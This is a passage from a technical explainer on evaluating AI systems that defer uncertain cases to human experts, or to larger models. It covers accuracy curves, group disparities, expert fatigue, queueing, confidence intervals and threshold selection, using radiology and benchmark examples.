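With score X, the program makes no mistakes on the scans it keeps, but it decides only 20 of the 100 positives. Positives make up 10% of all scans but only about 2% of the kept ones, so a program that called every kept scan healthy would be right on 97.6% of them. The radiologist receives the other 80 positives and 70 scans from healthy patients, so more than half of her scans are positive.

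### Reject curves for each class

When one class is rare, Fischer and Wollstadt recommend plotting precision and recall, as well as accuracy, at each deferral rate. Precision is the share of the program's positive answers that are right. Precision and recall both count only the kept cases, and both fell at high deferral rates on the adrenal tumour data.

Score Y shows how recall can fall while accuracy rises. It defers 50 of the 60 positives the program found but only 25 of the 40 it missed, so the program finds a smaller share of the positives it keeps. Accuracy still rises because 825 of the 850 kept scans are easy negatives.

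A recall curve can also mislead because, as with kept accuracy, the denominator shrinks as more cases are deferred. With score X, recall rises from 60% to 100% even though the program finds 20 positives instead of 60. Readers need the counts to see that drop.

Hasler and Fischer (2024), in *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, plot the counts directly. At each deferral rate, they stack the four numbers from the upper part of the table, so each becomes a band that narrows as the program defers more. For score X, the combined height of the two bands of positives would shrink from 100 to 20. Another version of the plot divides the counts by the number of kept cases, which makes accuracy and error rate easy to read but hides how few cases remain.

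One example has about 240 artificial cases, a third of them labelled "ill". Accuracy was fairly steady until the classifier had rejected about 70% of cases, and then rose steeply. A stacked plot showed that this was because the classifier had begun to reject the healthy people it had wrongly called ill, while it kept most of the ill people it had recognised. The accuracy curve would look the same if the classifier had rejected missed illnesses instead of false alarms.

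### Learned deferral and uncertainty in eye images

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested seven deferral methods on a dataset of 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which show glaucoma. A program that called every eye healthy would be about 97% accurate, so they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma.

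Two methods learned during training when to defer. One trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, and the other added a deferral rule to a group of trained classifiers. To vary the deferral rate, the researchers trained ten models of each kind with different penalties for deferring. The other five methods deferred images whose estimated uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The simplest used the network's output probability. Three others ran the network several times with slightly different weights or with random parts switched off, and the last compared ten separately trained networks.

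Without deferral, the methods correctly classified 85% to 98% of healthy eyes but only 39% to 71% of eyes with glaucoma. As the deferral rate rose, balanced accuracy on the remaining images rose for three of the uncertainty methods, including the simplest. It fell steadily for the method that switches off random parts of the network. For the two learned methods, it rose at first, then began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other.

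The two-stage learned method deferred eyes with glaucoma far more often than healthy ones. Wundram and Baumgartner call this an unwanted shortcut, because the method seemed to defer glaucoma cases whether or not the classifier would have got them right. They take the falling balanced accuracy as evidence.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Score Y also defers positives far more often than healthy patients (75 of 100 against 75 of 900) and lowers balanced accuracy from 78.9% to 70.0%. Yet it reduces missed positives from 40 to 15, whereas deferring 150 scans at random would leave about 34. A hospital might want a doctor to see most of its sick patients. The numbers of missed and wrongly flagged patients at each deferral rate would show whether the two-stage method was harmful or just deferred glaucoma cases more readily.

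Both types of method were hard to set to a chosen deferral rate. With the learned methods, slight changes in the deferral cost changed the rate greatly, and the researchers had trouble finding costs that gave high rates. With the uncertainty methods, they lowered the threshold in 200 steps, and a single step sometimes raised the deferral rate from modest to 100%. Some curves stop early because accuracy can't be calculated when the program keeps no cases.

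These jumps happened because many images had nearly the same uncertainty. One method's values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Ranking the images by uncertainty and deferring a fixed share from the top would have filled in the curves, except where values were exactly tied. Wundram and Baumgartner decided against finer steps, and a threshold that depends on the fifth decimal place would be fragile in a clinic.

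The test set had roughly 300 eyes with glaucoma, and fewer remained as the deferral rate rose, so the right-hand ends of the curves depend on few patients. The study also covers only one dataset and two learned methods, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Accuracy gaps between groups of people

Deferral can raise average accuracy while helping some groups of patients less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets of images and text, chosen because programs learn a misleading clue from them. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a program can learn to look for the tube on an X-ray. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may still be untreated.

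On all five datasets, average accuracy on the kept cases rose as the program deferred more. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy differed:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the program predicted hair colour, accuracy on this group fell.
- On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some deferral rates and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, where the program judged whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when the program deferred half of all cases. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

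Jones and colleagues also asked what would happen if deferral ignored groups. At each threshold, they counted the right and wrong answers the program kept, then drew the same number of each at random from all its right and wrong answers. The worst group did substantially better in this imaginary system than in the real one. The real systems were therefore helping the groups that already had high accuracy.

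A short calculation explains how deferral can lower a group's accuracy. Give each answer a margin, which equals the program's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in a group form a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Among answers with confidence t, the ratio of right to wrong ones is then

exp(2mt / s²).

If the program is right on more than half of the group, m is positive and the ratio rises with confidence, so deferring the least confident cases helps. If it is right on less than half, m is negative and its most confident answers are the least accurate, so deferral removes its better answers first. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for other symmetric curves.

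They also found a partial remedy. When they trained programs to be about equally accurate on every group before any deferral, deferring cases raised accuracy in all groups. But this training method requires a record of which group each training case belongs to, which hospitals don't always keep.

These results cover only the program's own answers. The whole system's gap also depends on how well the expert handles each group. When Madras and colleagues made their simulated decision-maker unreliable on younger defendants, learning to defer passed on fewer younger defendants and more older ones, especially compared with rejection learning. The most accurate of these systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup.

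### Is the expert as good on deferred cases as on others?

The earlier example, in which the program makes 150 errors, assumed that the radiologist is right on 95% of any set of scans. If she is right on only 80% of the 400 scans that policy B defers, system accuracy falls from 95% to 89%.

An expert's ordinary accuracy limits how much of such a drop can come from the choice of cases. A radiologist with 95% accuracy would misread 50 of the 1,000 scans if she read them all. Even if all 50 were among the 400 deferred scans, she would get 87.5% of the deferred scans right, and system accuracy would be 92%. Her accuracy on deferred scans could fall to 80% only if she reads less accurately than usual when working through them, or if the hospital measured her 95% on easier scans.

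Experts are likely to be less accurate on deferred cases if people and models find the same cases hard. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) measured this with non-clinicians recruited online. Participants who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

Suppose the radiologist shows a similar pattern, with 98% accuracy on scans the program reads correctly and 78% on those it gets wrong. Her accuracy on all 1,000 scans is still 95%.

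| Policy | Program errors among deferred scans | Radiologist right on deferred scans | System accuracy | If she were right on 95% of any set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 deferred | 60% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| A's score, 400 deferred | 32.5% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| B, 400 deferred | 30% | 92.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% |

Scores that are better at finding the program's errors send harder scans to the radiologist. Assuming that the radiologist is 95% accurate on all scans therefore overestimates accuracy slightly more for the better score. At 400 deferrals, A's score leads B's by 0.8 points, not the 1.0 calculated under that assumption.

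A change in the mix of cases can also affect how experts read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The first reading took place during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the second in a later reader study that presented the mammograms together. In both settings, two radiologists read each exam and discussed disagreements.

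| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI support | 75% | 86% |

The exams were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the change. Radiologists who see cancer in half of their exams probably become quicker to suspect it, although other differences between a study and daily screening may have contributed. Under score X, about 53% of the deferred scans are positive, close to the share in the reader study. If these rates applied to pneumonia, the radiologist would find about 65 of the 80 deferred positives instead of 49, but she would raise about 23 false alarms instead of one.

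Studies that reuse old readings can't show how experts would read once most of the easy cases were removed from their work. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), for example, retrospectively evaluates a system that decides the mammograms it is certain about and refers the rest to a radiologist.

An expert's accuracy also depends on what they see alongside a deferred case. In the mammogram study, AI support helped radiologists clear many more healthy women. With it, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. In the experiment with online participants, people who saw the model's prediction were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who didn't. If a hospital measures its radiologist's accuracy without showing the program's answer, that accuracy may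 change when the hospital displays the answer in daily use.

### Queues

Deferring more cases can make the expert slower to respond even if her accuracy stays the same. Suppose the program receives 40 scans an hour and defers a fraction d of them to a radiologist who can read an average of ten an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where scans arrive at random and reading times vary, the average time from deferral to diagnosis is 1 / (10 − 40d) hours.

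| Deferral rate | Average time to diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 30 minutes |
| 24% | 2.5 hours |
| 25% or more | grows without limit |

Raising the deferral rate from 20% to 24% adds two hours to the wait, so a fixed penalty per deferral can be badly wrong when the radiologist is nearly at capacity.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the penalty for deferring a query depends on the length of the expert's queue. In the experiments, a wrong answer from the language model adds a penalty of 1, a review adds 0.25, and each waiting query adds 0.03 per round. The simulated expert is always right and finishes a query in 35% of rounds, so each query takes about three rounds on average. A deferred query must wait for those ahead of it. The best policy therefore defers only if the expected penalty for an error exceeds the combined penalty for the review and the added waiting.

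By the paper's formulas, the system should defer fewer answers when more queries are waiting for the expert. In the last round, it should defer an answer with less than a 69% chance of being right if no queries are waiting. This threshold falls to 35% with four queries waiting and 9% with seven. In the experiments, policies that took the queue into account generally did much better than those that ignored it, except when the expert could finish every query before the next arrived.

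### Fatigue

Reading more cases may also make the expert less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical day has 50. They built a test with simulated experts whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already deferred. Their accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve and doesn't recover until the next session.

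Each CIFAR-100 session has 200 images, and the classifier alone is right on 65% of them. The table shows what would happen to an expert with settings in the middle of the paper's range if the system deferred images at random.

| Images deferred | Expert's accuracy on the next one | Average accuracy on deferred images | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 65% |
| 50 | 84% | 87% | 70% |
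| 78 | 65% | 83% | 72% |
| 100 | 51% | 77% | 71% |
| 150 | 45% | 67% | 66% |
| 200 | 45% | 61% | 61% |

With random deferral, accuracy now rises above both the classifier's and the expert's instead of following a straight line between them, because the system uses the expert while she is fresh and the classifier for the rest. After about 78 images, she is no more accurate than the classifier is on average, although her own average for the session so far is still 83%. A manager who looked only at that average would send her too many images.

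Zhang and colleagues' method bases each decision partly on how many cases it has already deferred. They train it by trial and error, with penalties that keep the deferral rate within a chosen range. It was more accurate than four existing approaches at every deferral rate they compared, on all four image datasets. They also report that the expert and classifier together were more accurate than either alone at every rate between 0% and 100%. In the table, random deferral is also more accurate than either alone up to a rate of about 80%, so that result is rather weak evidence that a method chooses its cases well.

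The simulated expert is equally likely to misclassify easy and hard images. If tired experts make mistakes mainly on hard cases, a system would need to consider difficulty and fatigue together, and these tests can't measure how well it would do that.

### Changes over the working day

An expert's accuracy may also change with the time of day, even if she has received few cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks while labelling the CIFAR-10H photographs, but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the halves of their session.

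They trained two systems to follow such changes. One has a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence of 50 images. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier images, including whether the expert was right on those it deferred to her. The table compares both systems with ordinary learning to defer, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The last column uses the annotators' real answers, 200 from each.

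| Annotator | Ordinary system | Output for each position | Recurrent network | Its gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 3.8 points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points (not significant) |

The gains with real answers are close to those with simulated answers, which is reassuring because real annotators also find some images harder than others. But each system had its own deferral rate, so the figures don't show how much of the gain would remain if all of them deferred equally often.

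For chest X-rays, the expert was a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and partly recovered after a midday break. Both new systems raised the average AUROC, the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, from 0.79 to 0.84. The researchers based the fatigue pattern on a study of radiology residents but exaggerated it to make differences between the methods clearer, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain. With simulated hate-speech moderators, the recurrent network raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

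Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the system receives it only for cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check whether she has.

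What a hospital should do about the expert's decline depends on its cause. In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert gets worse at the same pace however many cases she receives, so the system only has to choose when to defer. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, each deferral makes her slightly worse on all later cases, so deferring fewer cases in the morning leaves her more accurate in the afternoon. Recorded answers from a radiologist who read every scan can't separate the effect of workload from that of time of day, because the number of scans she had read increased as the day went on.

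## Will a measured difference hold on new cases?

When both policies defer 400 of the 1,000 scans, policy A's score leaves 20 errors among the kept scans and policy B's leaves 30. The difference is ten errors on this set, but on another 1,000 scans it could be 20 or zero. Chance accounts for part of any measured difference, and researchers can inflate the difference further by choosing thresholds after seeing the results.

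### How many cases are left to measure?

Engineers measure kept accuracy only on the scans the program keeps, so the estimate becomes less certain as the program defers more. Policy B was right on 570 of 600 kept scans, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit this result reasonably well, runs from 93.3% to 96.7%.

Suppose a stricter threshold leaves the program only 50 scans and it reads all of them correctly. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but a program with a true accuracy of 94.2% would also get all 50 right one time in twenty. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true accuracy is at least about 94%. One error would lower this bound to 91%.

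If a program is right on all n cases it keeps, the lower bound on its accuracy is 0.05^(1/n), or about 1 − 3/n. The virus classifier of Das and colleagues made no errors on the 62 cases it kept when it deferred 80% of cases. Its true error rate at that threshold could be as high as 4.7%, more than the 3.9% they measured at 50% deferral.

A larger test set helps, but it has to be much larger. At a deferral rate of 95%, the hospital would need 12,000 test scans to leave 600 for the classifier.

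The undetected error rate u and system accuracy don't have this problem, because both are calculated over all 1,000 scans. If the program keeps 50 scans and makes no errors on them, the true u is almost certainly below about 0.3%, because the program answers so rarely.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages error rates across coverage levels, including unreliable ones based on few kept cases. With 1,000 test cases, 5% of these error rates come from 50 or fewer kept cases. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimates of AURC are also slightly biased when the test set is limited.

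### Comparing two policies on the same cases

With the radiologist who is right on 95% of any set of scans, system accuracy at 400 deferrals is 96.0% using policy A's score and 95.0% using policy B's. Their separate 95% intervals, 94.8% to 97.2% and 93.6% to 96.4%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the scores could easily be equally good.

That conclusion doesn't account for both scores being tested on the same scans. An unusually hard set of scans lowers both accuracies, so much of the uncertainty in each figure cancels out in the difference. Suppose both scores defer the same 320 scans, and each defers another 80 that the other does not. The two systems can then differ only on those 160 scans. If only A's system is right on 14 of them and only B's is right on 4, A leads by 10 scans in 1,000.

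| How the engineers calculate the interval | A's lead in system accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As if each score had its own 1,000 scans | 1.0 points | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| From the 18 scans where the systems differ | 1.0 points | 0.2 to 1.8 |

Researchers often calculate such an interval by *paired resampling*. They draw 1,000 scans at random from the 1,000 test scans, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some scans appear more than once and others not at all. For each score, they defer the top-scoring 40% of this new set and calculate the system accuracy, then record the difference between the two accuracies. They repeat this at least a thousand times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences. The interval is the range of the differences that remain.

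Ranking the scans again in every draw keeps the two deferral rates equal. With fixed thresholds, the rates would differ by varying amounts across draws, so the interval would reflect how many scans each policy deferred as well as which ones.

The draws should also keep grouped cases together. If some patients have several scans, the engineers should draw patients instead of scans, because the program may misread all of one patient's scans for the same reason.

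Resampling test cases measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of them, because it treats the trained classifier as fixed. A researcher who claims that one *training method* is better than another also needs to repeat the training, since a second run of the same method can produce a different classifier and a different deferral rate.

### Why thresholds need separate data

Suppose the hospital requires a kept accuracy of 95% and wants as few deferrals as possible. If the engineers try every threshold on the test scans and stop at the first that reaches 95%, the program will probably fall short of 95% on new scans. Measured accuracy moves up and down by chance as the threshold changes, so they are likely to stop at a threshold where the program happened to do well on the test scans.

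The usual solution is to set the threshold on one set of labelled scans and measure the results on another. This makes the measurement unbiased, but it doesn't guarantee that the program meets the requirement. A threshold that only just reaches 95% on the first set will fall below 95% on new scans about half the time.

The engineers can allow a margin. To be 95% confident that a threshold chosen in advance gives at least 95% accuracy, they need about 20 errors or fewer among 600 kept scans, instead of 30. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses an algorithm with such a margin. For each possible threshold, the algorithm calculates the highest error rate compatible with the observed errors, with an allowance for trying many thresholds. It then chooses the threshold that keeps the most cases while this upper limit stays within the target. The researchers used half of their test data for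 this step and the other half to measure the result, and they allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the target.

Rabanser and Papernot also recommend such limits, along with a large separate dataset for setting thresholds. They suggest averaging thresholds from several splits so that the result depends less on any one split.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of a benchmark on pneumonia in children, measured how much choosing a threshold on the test labels can raise balanced accuracy. The threshold was for calling a case pneumonia, not for deferring it. Replacing the default threshold with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 9.0 points on average. Choosing the threshold on the test labels added another 8.3 points, a result the paper calls invalid and reports only to measure the gap. Some of this gap may be due to chance, but the paper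 attributes it mainly to differences between the validation and test data.

A threshold chosen on separate data also gives a slightly different deferral rate on the test set. If the engineers set it to defer 40% of one set of 1,000 scans and apply it to another 1,000, the new rate will usually fall between 36% and 44% by chance alone. Two policies that both aim for 40% could differ by several points, so researchers should report each policy's actual rate.

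Ranking the test scans by each score and deferring the top 40% makes the deferral rates exactly equal. The ranking doesn't use the correct diagnoses, so it gives neither score an unfair advantage. A hospital that must decide on each scan as it arrives can't rank a whole batch, so it has to use a fixed threshold and accept that its deferral rate will vary.

### When the new cases are different

A deferral rate can shift much more when the data change. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, measured this in a cascade of two image classifiers. The small model passed a photograph to the large one whenever its confidence was below 0.7, a threshold that stayed fixed throughout. They trained both models on clean photographs, then tested them on 30-frame sequences in which blur, snow, fog or other disturbances gradually degraded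 each picture.

| Photographs | Deferred | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 50.5% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, degraded | 34% to 39% | 80% to 85% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, degraded | 59% to 62% | 51% to 59% |

The small model deferred fewer pictures as they got worse, although one might expect it to become less confident and defer more. The cascade therefore relied more on the small model as the pictures became harder. The cascade's answers also changed less often from frame to frame, but Mitra and colleagues warn that this apparent stability is misleading. Their figures don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the lower deferral rate, because degraded pictures can also make both models less accurate.

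The share of cases that exceed a fixed threshold can rise or fall on new data. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a study of language models, set a threshold on an internal signal so that 10% of positions in a large collection of text would exceed it. The rate held on other text from the same collection, but it fell to 3.8% on answers with many numbers and rose to 12.7% on a set of chat instructions.

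A change in the data can also damage the ranking itself. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to their eye photographs, the two-stage learned method lost balanced accuracy with every increase in deferral. Only the two methods that run the network with slightly different weights still worked as expected. With the one-stage learned method, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led to fewer deferrals. On photographs from a new camera, none of the models classified well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful.

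A hospital can track its deferral rate without knowing any correct diagnoses. If a program that normally defers 40% of 1,000 daily scans suddenly defers 30%, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting the threshold so that the program defers 40% again would restore the radiologist's usual workload, but the engineers would need newly labelled scans to find out whether it also restored accuracy.

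### Choosing the best setting afterwards

Researchers often try many settings and report the best one. Suppose 36 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers test each on its own set of 1,000 cases. The best of the 36 would appear 82.7% accurate on average. The exaggeration is smaller when all the settings are tested on the same cases, because their results then rise and fall together. The same problem affects a Pareto front drawn from many training runs.

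In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for a cascade. They tested inexpensive models that judge whether a text contains a certain type of error and give a probability for their verdict. For each of five error types, they put the three most accurate models in order, best first. Each of the first two models passed its least confident cases to the next. Each of the two deferral rates could be 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, which makes 36 combinations.

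The researchers first reported the combination with the highest balanced accuracy on all the cases, which they call the peak. They then used *cross-fitting*. They divided the cases into five parts, chose the rates and thresholds on four and tested on the fifth, until each part had served once as the test set. They repeated this with five different divisions. The table compares the cascade with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model that costs far more to run.

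| Type of error | Peak accuracy | Cross-fitted accuracy | Peak lead over GPT-6 Sol (95% interval) | Cross-fitted lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 82.2% | 81.7% | 0.6 (−1.9 to 3.0) | 0.1 (−2.3 to 2.5) |
| Invented facts | 84.6% | 84.4% | 2.57 (0.02 to 5.14) | 2.34 (−0.22 to 4.76) |
| Claims the source doesn't support | 84.6% | 84.2% | 1.95 (0.38 to 3.57) | 1.59 (−0.07 to 3.19) |
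| Internal contradictions | 73.3% | 73.3% | −3.9 (−5.9 to −1.8) | −3.9 (−5.8 to −1.8) |
| Ignored instructions | 71.8% | 71.4% | −7.1 (−9.4 to −4.9) | −7.4 (−9.7 to −5.0) |

Choosing the peak after seeing the results added at most 0.52 points. That was enough to change the conclusion of two comparisons with GPT-6 Sol, whose intervals exclude zero at the peak but include it after cross-fitting. The estimates hardly changed, and one of the peak intervals started at only 0.02. The cascade may well be better on those two types, but the evidence was already weak before the correction.

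The cascade's gains over its own best member are more secure. The gains for the first three types fell from 3.3, 1.9 and 1.9 points to 2.8, 1.7 and 1.6, but every interval still excluded zero. For internal contradictions, in all 25 fits, the best setting was to defer no cases.

Even the cross-fitted figures may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues chose and ordered the three models using all the cases. They tested only the choice of rates and thresholds on separate data.

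A wider choice of settings can make the final system worse. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight language models, chose the models and thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another. Allowing up to three, four or five models instead of two can't lower the best accuracy on the first part, since every two-model cascade is still available. On the test data, raising the limit gave no average gain in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. With one learned deferral score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, average test accuracy fell by 0.95, 1.33 and 1.57 points as the limit rose from two models to three, four and five.

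### Deferral rates fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid choosing a favourable deferral rate after the test by committing to their rates beforehand. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) fixed rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in a configuration file. It gives part of the file's digital fingerprint and labels its later analyses exploratory. A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed, but it doesn't prove when the file was written, the way a public registry does.

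Li (2026) used such a registry in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. Li trained a small language model to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The test set had 1,218 questions about 333 articles. The expert was Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without special training for this task. Before the small model answered any test questions, Li registered four deferral rates and five ways of choosing which questions to defer.

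| Deferred | Lowest confidence first | Learned rule | Random deferral | Larger model's highest confidence first | Perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.35% | 93.35% | 92.18% | 92.69% | 95.73% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.63% | 91.66% | 92.61% | 95.73% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 89.66% | 91.14% | 92.45% | 95.73% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 87.77% | 90.11% | 92.61% | 95.73% |

Li calculated the intervals by resampling whole articles 1,000 times, because answers about the same article are not independent. Li detected no difference between the learned rule and simple confidence at any of the four deferral rates. All four intervals for the difference lie between −0.48 and +0.41 percentage points, so a difference of more than about six questions in 1,218 is unlikely. At 10% deferral, the separate interval for each method is more than three points wide, which is too wide to show that the difference is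 this small.

The result may not apply to other pairs of models. The small model alone was right on 92.69% of questions, and the larger one on only 87.52%. Few deferrals could help a learned rule, because the larger model was right on only 37 of the questions the small one got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small one got right. At 30% and 50% deferral, choosing by low confidence did worse than choosing at random, because the larger model was especially weak on the questions that were hard for the small one.

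At 10% deferral, the system was 0.66 points more accurate than the small model alone, a gain of eight questions. Someone who picked the best of the four deferral rates after seeing the results might have presented this gain as a benefit of deferral. Li had no confidence interval for the difference and claims no improvement. The released model answers every question itself.

This comparison is also limited as evidence because the registration lists the deferral analysis as secondary and descriptive. The four main criteria concern the small model's accuracy and the quality of its probabilities. Li had already tested an earlier model on the same questions, and those results influenced three design decisions, including the decision not to defer. Li disclosed all three before testing the released model.

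The small model made no errors on the 427 answers in which it was most confident, about 35% of the total. Li didn't calculate an interval for this point. If the answers were independent, the true error rate among such answers could be as high as 0.7%. This upper limit should be somewhat higher, since several of the questions may concern the same article.
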